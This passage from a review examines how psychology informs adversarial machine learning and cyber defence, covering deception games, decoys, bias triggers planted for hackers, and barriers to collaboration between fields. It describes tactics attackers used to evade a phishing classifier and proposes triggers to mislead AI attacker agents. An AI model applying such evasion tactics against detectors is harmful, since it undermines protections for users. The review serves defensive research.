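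The gap between 33% and about 80% makes people look more irrational than they were. Attacking after a warning has the same expected score as withdrawing, so the prediction that players won't attack depends entirely on how they are assumed to break ties. Total scores did not differ between the three conditions. With slightly fewer false warnings, attacking after a warning would have lost points on average, and the experiment would have been a clearer test of rationality.

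Cranford and colleagues ran the instance-based model 1,000 times in each condition. With true and false warnings, its attack rate typically differed from people's by about 4 percentage points and correlated with theirs across trials (r = 0.72). The model also reproduced the variety among players, some of whom obeyed most warnings, while almost half attacked in more than 95% of trials.

The model explains persistence by storing both what a player expected and what happened. If a player expects to gain 6 but loses 5, the two memories average 0.5, which is above zero, so the player may attack again. Cranford and colleagues treat this as a form of confirmation bias. An earlier version of the model stored only actual outcomes and attacked after about half the warnings. The team therefore had to revise the model's structure to match people's behaviour, although it kept standard values for most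 settings.

The model also performed worse in the condition that showed the rate of false warnings. It used this rate and attacked too rarely, whereas people seemed to ignore it. The version of the model without this information predicted these participants better.

*Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Gonzalez, 2020), a conference talk, proposed using the model to adapt the warnings to each attacker. A program would track the attacker's experience, predict whether the next warning would work, and adjust the rate of warnings to keep them believable. Cranford and colleagues report that early versions of this method, and others that learned from human data, brought only "slight improvements" over defences that assume perfect rationality.

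One reason may be that many players ignored the warnings. In another experiment with the game, about 45% of participants did not seem to take them into account. A defender cannot influence these players much by changing how often warnings appear, even if the model predicts their actions accurately.

### Decoys that adapt to the attacker

A defence can adapt to human attackers without modelling their memory. For *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms* (2019), Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues recruited 304 people online to attack a network of five computers, some of which were decoys. Participants gained points for attacking a real computer and lost points for attacking a decoy. Each person played 50 rounds against one of three defences.

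The first defence always used the two most valuable computers as decoys. People quickly learned to avoid them and averaged 611.9 points out of a possible 750. The second defence chose decoys at random with probabilities from game theory, and people averaged 247.8. The third learned which decoys had caught the attacker while occasionally trying others, and people averaged 172.6.

The third defence used a general learning algorithm that doesn't model an opponent, so its success comes from adapting to results. Any defence based on a cognitive model should have to outperform it. However, the algorithm's advantage took at least 20 rounds to appear, so it would help less against someone who attacks only a few times.

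In this game, people's mistakes helped the game-theoretic defence. A player who always attacked the best computer could have expected about 447 points against this defence, but people scored little more than half that. In the Insider Attack Game, people's behaviour made the defence less effective than predicted. Defenders therefore can't assume that a human attacker will be easier to stop than a rational one.

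Gutierrez and colleagues also compared five models of the attackers. The two best were instance-based learning and a modified version of Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling is a standard algorithm that keeps a range of plausible success rates for each option, draws one rate at random from each range and picks the option with the highest draw. Neither model was better on every measure, so instance-based learning, which is based on a detailed theory of human memory, had no clear advantage over a simpler learning rule.

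### The GAMBiT experiments with skilled attackers

The players in these games didn't need any knowledge of computer security, but GAMBiT, a project in the ReSCIND programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, recruited people who had passed a test of hacking skills. Each participant spent two eight-hour days attacking a private copy of a simulated company network, looking for valuable data to steal (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*).

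The researchers planted "triggers" in the network, each designed to exploit a cognitive bias:

- For loss aversion, a notes file offered login details that promised quick access but carried a greater risk of detection.
- For base-rate neglect, in which people overlook how common something is, ordinary accounts had names ending in "-adm" that suggested administrator rights.
- For the availability heuristic, in which people rely on whatever comes to mind easily, worthless files had memorable names.
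- For confirmation bias and the sunk-cost fallacy (continuing because of effort already spent), altered commands and a password-protected decoy encouraged attackers to persist with dead ends.

Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, report results for 61 people. Nineteen attacked a network with triggers in mid-2024, 20 attacked one without triggers from November, and 22 attacked one with revised triggers in early 2025. (The dataset paper gives 20 for the last group.)

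The researchers measured bias by writing rules that sorted recorded commands into "rational" and "biased" actions. With the "-adm" accounts, for example, the rules counted checking an account's rights as rational and trying to use it immediately as biased. But someone with 16 hours to attack a network may reasonably try an account before checking its rights, because trying it takes seconds and might work.

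Attackers without triggers got further into the network, but the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.0495). Most participants never got beyond the second of 12 levels, so the measure had little room to show an effect. The commands participants typed showed a stronger result. In the control group, 67.8% of commands concerned the 13 computers on the route to the most valuable data, compared with 49.5% in the 2025 trigger group (p = 0.003). The trigger group also set off more security alerts on one important computer (p = 0.038).

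If the usual 5% risk of a false positive were split across these three tests, each would need a p-value below about 0.017, and only the result for commands would meet that threshold. Some individual triggers had no detectable effect. The "-adm" accounts did not significantly increase attempts to use administrator accounts or delay attackers' first attempt to gain higher access. An altered command that closed the attacker's session did not lead to more attempts to reconnect.

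The groups also attacked at different times, and the researchers improved the equipment and procedures between experiments. Only 42 of the 64 people scheduled for the last two groups finished, which could have made the groups differ in skill or patience.

Even a reliable difference wouldn't prove that the triggers worked through cognitive biases, because the control network had nothing in their place. Extra files and accounts give any attacker more to investigate, even a perfectly rational one. A better control would contain the same number of decoys without the psychological design, to test whether ordinary decoys waste as much of attackers' time.

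Beltz and colleagues also suggest that stress and fatigue make attackers more vulnerable to bias. They show one participant who interacted with more triggers towards the end of the experiment, but acknowledge that this person may not have come across them earlier.

### Measuring loss aversion and ambiguity aversion

Two further ReSCIND studies tried to detect biases from attackers' records. *Quantifying Loss Aversion in Cyber Adversaries via LLM Analysis* (Hans, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) used notes that professional penetration testers wrote while attacking a simulated network. GPT-4o divided the notes into actions and identified persistence techniques, which help an intruder keep access to a system. The researchers reasoned that a strongly loss-averse attacker would use more of these techniques.

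Participants used about 14 persistence techniques on average. Those who described themselves as less willing to take risks tended to use more, but the correlation was not significant (r = −0.43, p = 0.065). Willingness to take risks was significant in a regression with three other factors (p = 0.045), but the regression as a whole was not (p = 0.133). Hans and colleagues report 17 participants, although their statistics imply 19.

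The study had no comparison condition, and its link to loss aversion is indirect, because someone can dislike risk without weighing losses more heavily than gains. The study also included two measures of resistance to framing, which are closer to Tversky and Kahneman's work on gains and losses, but neither was significantly related to the number of persistence techniques. Even without loss aversion, keeping access to a system is sensible for anyone who plans to return the next day.

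In *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies*, Carney, Hans and colleagues (2025) looked for ambiguity aversion, a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. In the classic demonstration, people bet on the colour of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on. Similarly, an attacker might choose to attack well-documented software over a custom program whose weaknesses are unknown.

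Carney and colleagues built a computational model that estimates the probability that an action reflects this bias, and applied it to 1,583 observations from 29 GAMBiT participants. The ambiguity model's estimates averaged 0.21, compared with 0.44 for the project's model of loss aversion. But the ambiguity model gave a probability above 0.5 for 15% of observations, while the loss-aversion model never did.

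The analysis by Carney and colleagues compares two programs rather than people in two conditions. A higher average estimate for loss aversion does not mean it was the more common bias, because nobody had independently established which actions reflected either one. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and say that both models need calibration with more data.

They also point out that participants faced no serious penalty for being caught. This affects the main GAMBiT results too, since a noisy shortcut is a better choice when detection has minor consequences. Attackers who risked prison might avoid the same shortcut, whatever their biases.

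### What attackers of machine-learning systems do

All of these experiments concern attacks on computer networks, and none models how a person chooses an attack on an image classifier or a language model. The closest evidence is in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which describes attacks on working systems and argues that most attackers use simple tactics.

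The main case in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" is a commercial phishing detector. The pages it was unsure about included 100 likely attempts at evasion. The most common tactics were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Some attackers left out the name or the logo.

Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't be certain how an attacker made a page. They also looked only at pages about which the detector was uncertain, so they would have missed a gradient-based attack that made the detector confident a phishing page was safe.

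A contest provides some evidence about how people choose between methods. Entrants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors accepted them, without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded on every page and detector. The organisers ranked them by how many queries they had sent to the detectors, from 320 for the winners to 9,982 for the fourth-placed team.

The winners had planned to copy the detectors' behaviour in a substitute model, which takes many queries. When they saw that the leading team had used only a few hundred, they relied on their knowledge of web pages instead, so the scoring rule influenced their choice of attack. The two people who worked on the winning entry used the fewest queries but finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12 with 608 queries. This is useful evidence about four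 successful teams, but not a model that could predict what another attacker would do.

Large systems also make sophisticated attacks less attractive by surrounding the model with other defences. Facebook checks whether an action is automated, whether the account is genuine and whether its activity looks normal before a classifier examines the content. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which check stopped it, and so has no clear signal to guide the next attempt. The head of AI at the security company Sophos adds that building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern takes more resources than calculating an adversarial example.

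Worst-case tests still matter, because today's attacks are partly a response to today's defences. If blurring a logo works, an attacker has no reason to learn about gradients. Once a company blocks blurring, the attacker may look for a better method, and records of past attacks can't show how well the defence will hold against it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that powerful attackers may turn to these models in future. A company can use worst-case tests to find weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and records of real attacks to decide which to fix first.

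### Managing attack risk without a robust model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that many companies can manage the risk from a weakness in their model more cheaply than by training a robust one. Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs, and training one can take 100 to 1,000 times more computation than training an ordinary one.

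They calculate when the loss of accuracy is worth accepting. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model makes no more errors on attacked inputs than on others. If every error costs the same, the two models break even when

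z = A × p

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. In 10,000 inputs, it makes 495 errors on the 9,900 ordinary ones and gets all 100 attacks wrong, a total of 595. To do at least as well, the robust model can make no more than 595 errors, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate.

Real robust models often lose far more than that. In Dapello and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 75.6% to 62.4%. By this formula, even if adversarial training stopped every attack, that loss would be worthwhile only if attacks made up more than 17% of inputs.

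The result changes if attacks cost more than ordinary errors. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan system. An honest borrower who receives a loan by mistake may repay it, but a criminal may move the money abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, a robust model with only about 86.3% accuracy breaks even with the 95% accurate model. A company therefore needs to estimate both the cost and the frequency of attacks carefully.

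Other measures can make a robust model unnecessary. A company can use cryptographic signatures to detect changes to its training data, which reduces the risk of poisoning. To counter attackers who try to extract private information, it can use differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model reveals about any one person in its data. A model that only employees use is less exposed than a fraud detector that criminals can probe. Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models where attacks are realistic and no better protection exists.

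Their formula treats the frequency of attacks as fixed, but attackers respond to success. If criminals discover that a loan system is easy to fool, attacks could rise from 1% of applications to 10%. Adversarial risk analysis instead makes the probability of an attack depend on the defence.

### When the attacker is an AI agent

Models of human attackers may not apply to AI attackers. Cherep and colleagues in 2025 and Halimeh and colleagues in 2026 found that AI agents were sensitive to nudges, but those agents were playing a game or shopping, so the findings only suggest which triggers might work on an agent that attacks a network.

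Some triggers seem more likely to carry over than others. An account name ending in "-adm" might mislead a language model because, like a best-seller label, the name works through the meaning of words. Fatigue and frustration would have no direct equivalent. An agent also doesn't have to forget as people do. If it keeps a complete log and weights every outcome equally, its estimate will be 5 rather than 8.8 in the instance-based learning example. It might instead give too much weight to whatever appears last in its log, which would look like human recency but have a different cause.

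A defence tuned to one version of an agent could also fail against the next, because a model update can reverse the agent's preferences, as Allouah and colleagues saw. Human biases change much more slowly, so a defender could rely on them for longer.

Researchers could test this directly by running agents through the GAMBiT network with the triggers, with ordinary decoys and with neither. They could start every run from the same state and repeat each condition hundreds of times, which would solve the problem of small groups. The results would apply only to the models and settings tested.

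AI agents may change attackers' costs more than their biases. Apruzzese and colleagues' argument depends on sophisticated attacks being expensive to build, and an agent that can write and test code might do much of that work. Suppose agents halve the cost of a gradient-based attack in the earlier phishing detector example, to between 10 and 60. The probability that the attack is worthwhile rises from 30% to 80%, and the company's expected loss from leaving that route open rises from 30 to 80. The company should then protect itself against gradient-based attacks, which was already the right choice under the worst-case rule before the cost fell.

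## What surveys, interviews and literature counts show about the barriers

Experiments on human attackers, viewers and advised decision-makers are a very small part of research on adversarial machine learning. Fan and colleagues (2025) judged that only 9 of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, or about one in a thousand, engaged meaningfully with human factors.

### How the count arrived at nine papers

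The papers came from a public list of preprints on adversarial examples, all from a single server. The security researcher who kept the list called an early version "unfiltered" (Carlini, 2018). Fan and colleagues used the entries for 2021 to 2025 but seem to have stopped early in 2025, since that year has only 646 papers, compared with 2,717 for 2024.

A program kept every paper whose title or abstract contained a keyword such as "human", "trust", "behavior" or "confidence". 5,719 papers (62%) passed, so this narrowed the list very little. In this field, "confidence" usually means a model's confidence, and "behavior" often means a network's. If the program also matched parts of words, the keyword "mental" would have matched every abstract containing "experimental".

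The next step compared the meaning of each abstract with short descriptions of six topics: how people perceive perturbations, trust in AI, effects on decisions, usability, people's part in running an AI system, and ethical and social implications. Software turned each text into a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a stands for the abstract and b for the description. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, which suggests unrelated texts. The threshold was 0.4.

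Fan and colleagues then checked papers by hand. They don't report what they counted as meaningful engagement or how many papers reached this stage, so readers can't tell whether the software or the manual check removed most of the 5,719. Of the nine papers left, four were about trust, three about ethical and social implications, and two about perception. None were about the other three topics.

### Testing the count against known papers

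Fan and colleagues' results show no papers on human perception for 2021 or 2023, but several exist. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues published their forced-choice experiments, and Gaziv and colleagues published theirs on robust models. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study*, tested adversarial images on a diagnostic AI and on people. Fan and colleagues cite two of these three papers themselves.

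All three titles contain the word "human", so the keyword filter would have kept them. Either they were never on the list, or the similarity threshold or the manual check excluded them. Some were likely missing from the list, because researchers in psychology and medicine may publish in a journal without posting a preprint.

The size of the field also depends on how it is defined. Vassilev and colleagues reported more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, while the list used here has roughly 7,500 for the same period. Adversarial examples are only one part of adversarial machine learning, which also includes poisoning.

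The list stopped updating in September 2025, and a research group in Japan has continued it automatically. Waseda University's *New pages* explains that a classifier trained on the 13,697 original entries now selects papers based only on which words they use. In a test on papers kept out of its training, a randomly chosen listed paper had a 99.8% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unlisted one. That test is easy if most unlisted papers are about unrelated topics, but the result suggests that listed papers share a distinctive vocabulary. A psychology paper about the same images could easily be left out if it used different words.

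By September 2026 the continuation had added 2,806 papers. None of the hundred highest-scoring titles that Waseda University lists for August 2026 mentions an experiment with people, although one describes its perturbations as "imperceptible", which is a claim about what people can perceive. These titles are weak evidence because a paper can include a small human study without mentioning it in the title, and the ranking favours papers worded like those already on the list.

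The count of nine is therefore low both because relevant papers are scarce and because the selection was narrow. If Fan and colleagues missed 95% of the relevant papers, the true number would be 180, which is still only about 2% of the list. Their general conclusion can hold even if they missed many papers, but their exact figure is not a reliable estimate. Reading a random sample of papers in full would give a better estimate. If readers found experiments with people in 4 of 400 papers, for example, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.5%.

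Even an accurate count of these six topics would not measure how much cognitive science has influenced the field, because networks with a simulated visual cortex and models of an attacker's memory fit none of them.

### Citations and joint authorship

Citations are a weaker form of contact between fields, but researchers can count them more consistently. In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) selected the 3,962 papers about language models from 25,843 papers in seven leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,006 (25%) cited at least one psychology publication. Together, these papers cited 2,544 different psychology works, including a group on psychological measurement and on judgement and decision-making.

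The 25% can't be compared directly with one paper in a thousand, because a paper counted toward the 25% if it had at least one reference to psychology. The sample also covers language-model research in general rather than attacks specifically. Jiang and colleagues left out any cited work that their database classed as both psychology and computer science. Joint work is likely to carry both labels, so the method may miss some of the closest contact between the fields.

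They also warn that AI researchers may choose a psychological theory because it is famous rather than because it fits, or treat variety in a model's output as if it were human creativity. Shared words can mislead too. In psychology, "attention" means selecting some information for further processing, while in a language model it is a calculation of how strongly each part of a text should influence the others. *A Review of Incorporating Psychological Theories in LLMs* (2026) describes a growing consensus that psychology is essential to work on language models, but finds gaps in how researchers apply it.

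Joint authorship is stronger evidence of collaboration than a citation. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) ranks disciplines by their number of collaborative links. On language-model papers, computer science has the most links (1,392), followed by medicine (1,019). Psychology is not in the top five for language-model papers or for machine learning more broadly. Large disciplines have more potential co-authors, so the ranking partly reflects size. But medicine's position shows that computer scientists can work extensively with a field whose training and methods are very different from theirs.

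### The National Academies' diagnosis

These counts can't show why collaboration is rare. *The Role of Social, Behavioral, and Decision Sciences in Security Science* (2017), a chapter in a US National Academies report on cybersecurity research, offers one explanation. The chapter is based on expert judgement about a much wider field than adversarial machine learning, and it predates almost all the experiments on AI agents and human attackers.

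According to the National Academies, the main psychological barrier is that people who design and run systems are too confident in their own intuitive theories of how others behave, so they see no need to ask a specialist. Researchers who study how people use computers have a motto, "You are not the user," to warn against this habit.

Goodfellow and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that people could read their altered digits. Harding and colleagues' similarity ratings contradicted another team's claim that people could not see its perturbations.

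The main institutional barrier is that social, behavioural and decision scientists are "largely absent" from the cybersecurity research community. The National Academies argue that without them, security researchers often can't recognise which behavioural expertise they need, recruit the right people or judge those people's claims. The researchers then improvise their own methods and fall below scientific standards in areas such as experimental design and controlling for confounding variables. Behavioural scientists also have little experience of applying their work to security.

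Adding a behavioural scientist to a team does not guarantee a well-controlled experiment. Harding and colleagues' team included decision researchers, and the GAMBiT experiments drew on research into cognitive biases, but neither had well-matched comparisons.

Career incentives are another barrier. The National Academies say that security research must offer social scientists a compelling career benefit, such as publications in social-science journals that count towards tenure, or projects that graduate students can use for their dissertations. A psychologist who spends two years helping to build a defence may have to publish the work in a venue that the psychology department doesn't recognise. The chapter gives no figures for how often this happens, so its account of the problem is informed opinion.

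It also distinguishes collaboration from consultation. In a consultation, engineers might finish a phishing detector and then ask a psychologist to improve the wording of its warnings. In a collaboration, the psychologist would help decide what the detector should do and how to test it before anyone built it. The National Academies recommend treating behavioural scientists as equal partners and using researchers trained in several disciplines as "translators". They consider it dangerous for security researchers to read a single psychology paper, or a second-hand account of one, without knowing how well other research supports the finding.

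Researchers raised similar concerns in 2025. Jiang and colleagues' warnings about famous theories closely resemble the concern about single papers. Allred and colleagues concluded that more than fifty years of research on judgement and decision-making had developed in isolation from newer research on misleading information. Researchers who study misleading information mostly ask people whether a statement is true, while decision researchers have scarcely examined how such information affects people's choices.

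Both of those research areas study people, so a clash between computing and psychology can't explain their isolation. A shared interest in human behaviour is evidently not enough to bring two groups of researchers together.

### Why companies leave models undefended

Barriers to using defences differ from barriers between disciplines, because a company can ignore a defence that engineers developed without help from other disciplines. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people who built machine-learning models or prepared data for them, for an average of 80 minutes each. They recruited participants through a freelancing website and did not mention security in the advertisement, to avoid favouring people interested in it.

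Nearly half of the participants had not heard of adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever implemented a defence against it. Almost none had tested a model with attacks before releasing it, and none monitored models in use for attacks. Some confused the subject with generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator by setting two networks against each other.

Mink and colleagues grouped the causes under three headings:

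- **Knowledge.** Participants learned what their projects, employers and courses required, and this almost never included attacks on models. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. Three participants had met the subject at university, but none of them could describe a defence in concrete terms. Others found the research papers hard to follow or learned about attacks from podcasts.
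- **Risk assessment.** Participants knew how to test ordinary software but did not apply the same habits to models. Some worried that their data might leak without realising that a trained model could reveal it.
- **Organisation.** Companies had not made clear who was responsible for protecting models, and security teams had little contact with machine-learning teams. Employers put other goals first, and participants lacked defences that were ready to use in a product.

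One participant said, "I consider computer science and cybersecurity completely separate fields." So some practitioners see a boundary between machine learning and security even before psychology is added. The exception was a data scientist in defence intelligence, who regularly dealt with adversaries and had colleagues who were experts in attacks on models. Even that team often had to persuade its data suppliers that the threat was real.

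The sample was small, mostly male and no older than 37, and freelancers may work differently from permanent staff. Mink and colleagues wanted to identify barriers rather than measure how common they are, and they don't generalise from their figures. Earlier research supports parts of their account. They cite interviews by Kumar and colleagues, who found that most organisations lacked tools to protect their models. They also cite interviews by Bieringer and colleagues, in which some participants considered the threat somebody else's responsibility. A survey by Grosse and colleagues found that people's concern about attacks depended partly on how much they already knew.

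Going without a defence can be reasonable. Several participants worked on sales or financial forecasts based on a company's own records, which may give an outsider few chances to interfere. By the reasoning of Raff and colleagues, a robust model could lose such a company more accuracy than it saved. But a company that has never assessed the risk can't know whether this applies to it.

A ready-made testing tool or a clear assignment of responsibility might help most of these companies more than a better theory of human vision, since none of these causes is a shortage of psychologists. Behavioural research could still help, for example by testing which kinds of training or warning lead developers to check their models. Mink and colleagues suspect that simply explaining the risk may help, since several participants wanted to learn more once they heard about it. Others did not, and those who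 expressed interest in an interview may not go on to test their models.

The interviews also took place before companies widely used language-model agents. A company that rents an agent from a large developer may not be able to retrain it, so its main decisions are which model to choose, what the agent may do and who checks its actions.

### Differences of method

Researchers in the two fields also expect different things from an experiment. These differences are easy to document, but showing that they prevent joint work is much harder, because none of the studies above asked researchers why a collaboration failed or never began.

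Security researchers usually report a worst case, while behavioural researchers usually report an average. Suppose a warning lowers the share of people who accept an AI's wrong answer from 40% to 10%. A behavioural researcher would call this a large benefit, but a security researcher would ask what happens when the attacker knows about the warning. If the attacker can reword the answer so that it still convinces 35% of people, the warning's benefit against that attacker is only 5 percentage points.

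Finding that reworded answer also takes much longer with people than with models. An attacker can easily send a classifier thousands of queries, but each new version of an attack on people needs more participants. This difficulty is well documented, but researchers can sometimes work around it, as Dezfouli and colleagues did by training their adversary on a model of human choice.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes another difference between the fields, which is that they have two "cultures" of working with data about people. Psychologists use the data to test theories of the mind, while machine-learning researchers use it to predict what people will do, largely without such theories.

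Kleinberg et al. give the example of a program that reads X-rays. Developers usually train such a program on radiologists' diagnoses, so it learns to predict what a radiologist will say. A hospital wants the radiologist's considered judgement, which may be different. Kleinberg et al. cite studies suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start, but they know of no such program that takes fatigue into account.

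Adversarial machine learning has a similar problem, because it uses people's labels as the standard of correctness. Elsayed and colleagues' participants mislabelled some unaltered photographs that they saw only briefly. Those labels shouldn't be treated as the truth, because the participants might have answered differently after a proper look. Kleinberg et al. make a strong case that the two cultures exist and that ignoring psychology can cause errors, but they did not survey researchers about whether the difference discourages collaboration.

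A benchmark such as RobustBench ranks finished systems on a shared test, while a controlled experiment changes one feature and keeps everything else the same, which can show why a system works. The two approaches can overlap, as when Dapello and colleagues also tested the components of their simulated visual cortex separately. Pressure to improve a benchmark score plausibly leaves less time for such work, but these sources don't measure that pressure.

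Publication schedules may cause similar trouble. Six of the seven venues in Jiang and colleagues' sample are conferences, whereas psychologists publish mostly in journals. Elsayed and colleagues presented the brief-viewing experiment at a conference in 2018, and the journal article with the forced-choice experiments appeared in 2023. The new experiments, rather than the journal, may have taken most of those five years. Still, a computer scientist who needs regular conference papers might not be able to wait that long, and the image classifiers could be out of date by then. Mink and colleagues presented their interviews at a leading computer-security conference, so research on people is not confined to psychology journals.

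Experiments on people normally require ethical review, which researchers usually don't need if they attack only a classifier. Mink and colleagues had to obtain approval from an ethics board and a data protection office. A study that deceives people or tries to worsen their decisions would probably face closer scrutiny than an interview. This could discourage teams used to starting experiments immediately, but there is no evidence here of how long approval takes or how many projects it prevents.

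### Whether collaboration is rare because it has brought little benefit

A simpler explanation for the lack of joint work is that researchers have tried ideas from psychology and biology and found that other methods work better. Kleinberg et al. describe a general form of this view, that theory becomes less valuable as data becomes more plentiful. They reject it for problems where the goal is to learn what people think or want, because more data on behaviour improves only the prediction of behaviour. Their argument is weaker for a defence that aims only to keep an image's label unchanged.

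Results on defences partly support this explanation. Larger networks and more training data have raised robust accuracy more than any simulation of the visual system has. A general learning algorithm also provided the best defence in Gutierrez and colleagues' decoy game. A laboratory that can gain a percentage point or two of robust accuracy with more computation has little reason to pay for a psychologist instead.

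But a benchmark can show only the benefits it measures. Bartoldson and colleagues needed human judgements to discover that some of their network's remaining "errors" were on images that no longer showed the original object. Robust accuracy doesn't measure whether a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis or a shopping agent overpays. In these cases, behavioural measurement is part of the result, and computation can't replace it.

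The National Academies describe a security project in which social and organisational analysis had a large practical effect. Engineers had treated spam mainly as a problem of identifying and filtering messages. Researchers instead followed the payments and found that very few companies handled most purchases of the advertised products. When banks stopped working with the spammers, the amount of spam fell significantly, because changing banks is far harder for a spammer than changing email addresses. The project relied on economics rather than cognitive psychology, so it supports wider collaboration but does not show that theories of perception or bias would have helped.

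Low benefit and low collaboration can also cause each other. If few behavioural scientists take part, they will produce few useful results, and the lack of results will discourage others from joining. Literature counts would look the same if the ideas themselves were of little use. A funder could test this by giving several teams the same security problem and budget, putting behavioural scientists on half of the teams from the start, and having independent attackers test every team's solution.

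## Case studies of joint projects

Without such a trial, the evidence on how the two fields work together comes from joint projects that went ahead. Four groups produced many of the experiments described so far. Their projects differ in who funded the work, who chose the problem and what resulted.

### Google's studies of human perception

Google's studies of human perception started within machine learning. Ian Goodfellow, who helped invent the fast gradient sign method, co-authored the 2018 paper on the brief-viewing experiment at Google Brain, which later became part of Google DeepMind. The team already knew that attacks transfer between models and asked whether they also transfer to people. Michael Mozer, a cognitive scientist who also works on neural networks, joined for the later forced-choice experiments.

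Elsayed and Mozer say they wanted to know whether people would show any sensitivity to adversarial images under controlled conditions, because the images seemed to reveal a basic difference between human and machine perception. Both worked for Google, and a company laboratory can start a study that mixes disciplines without waiting for an outside funder to approve it.

The work produced a conference paper, an article in *Nature Communications* and a method for detecting very small influences on perception. It has had less effect on engineering. As ideas for future research, Elsayed and Mozer suggest that developers could judge how closely a network's vision matches human vision by measuring people's susceptibility to its perturbations, and that a closer match might make models more robust. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks defences by accuracy under attack and doesn't measure how the perturbations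 affect people.

### Visual neuroscience and robust machine learning at MIT

The collaboration at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) joined groups already established in their own fields. James DiCarlo's laboratory studies how primates recognise objects, while Aleksander Madry's group works on robust machine learning and helped make multi-step adversarial training a standard defence. DiCarlo and Madry both co-wrote Guo and colleagues' study of monkey neurons. Madry and Guillaume Leclerc, a member of his group, also worked with Josh McDermott's hearing laboratory on the model metamers that Feather and colleagues tested.

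The simulated visual cortex came from DiCarlo's laboratory. David Cox, who directed a research laboratory that MIT runs with IBM, co-authored the work, so industry had a part in this project too.

Neuroscience has probably gained more from the exchange than security has. The MIT researchers used adversarially trained networks to control the activity of neurons in a monkey's brain, to change what people report seeing, and to find out which information a network discards. For security, the simulated cortex made networks more robust to very small perturbations but did little against perturbations of the usual size in Su and Kempe's test, and the leading defences still rely on adversarial training.

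A robust network is also easy to share. Once Madry's group had trained one, a neuroscientist could use it to make images without becoming an expert in attacks. Using a defence based on the brain takes more work, because engineers have to change their own network, retrain it and test it against adaptive attacks before they know whether the defence helps.

### Carnegie Mellon's Dynamic Decision Making Laboratory

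Cleotilde Gonzalez founded the Dynamic Decision Making Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002 and still directs it. Her first degree was in computer engineering, and her doctorate was in management information systems and human factors, the study of how people work with technology. Her curriculum vitae (Gonzalez, 2025) lists the grants that funded the laboratory's work on decisions and security, and who gave them. The amounts below are only the share that went to her or to Carnegie Mellon, except for the AI institute's figure.

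| Subject | Funder | Approximate amount | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of how people learn from experience (two grants) | National Science Foundation | $1.1 million | 2012–2019 |
| Behavioural research in a cybersecurity alliance | US Army | $2.5 million | 2013–2023 |
| Deception adapted to each attacker | US Army | $1.9 million | 2017–2023 |
| Robust learning and teams of people and bots | US Army, in a joint scheme with Australia | $1.5 million | 2021–2026 |
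| AI Institute for Societal Decision Making | National Science Foundation | $20 million | 2023–2028 |
| Defences based on attackers' psychology (ReSCIND) | US intelligence research agency | $1.8 million | 2024–2027 |

The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for research on the theory of choice, including instance-based learning models, while military and intelligence agencies paid to apply such models to security. The four security grants total $7.7 million, about seven times as much as the two NSF grants. The security funders therefore greatly influenced what the laboratory studied.

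Gonzalez worked on the deception grant with Christian Lebiere, who builds cognitive models, and Milind Tambe, who works on game theory and AI. All three co-wrote the Insider Attack Game study. The study used game theory to design the defence and predict how rational players would act, used cognitive modelling to make a rival prediction, and compared both predictions with what people did.

The grant on robust learning is the closest to adversarial machine learning. Gonzalez's partners include Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin, Ben Rubinstein of the University of Melbourne and Lujo Bauer of Carnegie Mellon, who helped make spectacle frames that mislead face recognition. But none of the journal papers and book chapters that Gonzalez lists for 2020 to early 2025 has a title about attacks on machine-learning models. Those on security cover subjects such as deceiving attackers, training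 people to recognise phishing, and when people install software updates. Her team's 2018 experiments with altered digits did not lead to a series of journal papers on adversarial examples.

The laboratory has a lasting connection to machine learning through the AI Institute for Societal Decision Making. Gonzalez is the institute's research co-director, in both the Machine Learning Department and the Department of Social and Decision Sciences. She lists Aarti Singh of Carnegie Mellon as her main partner on the grant. The institute is evidence that the two departments can share a large programme, but because it studies how AI can support decisions that affect society, it isn't evidence of joint work on adversarial attacks.

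### How the ReSCIND programme began

ReSCIND (Reimagining Security with Cyberpsychology-Informed Network Defenses) is a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. It is the largest of these attempts to make psychologists and security engineers work together, though it protects computer networks rather than machine-learning models.

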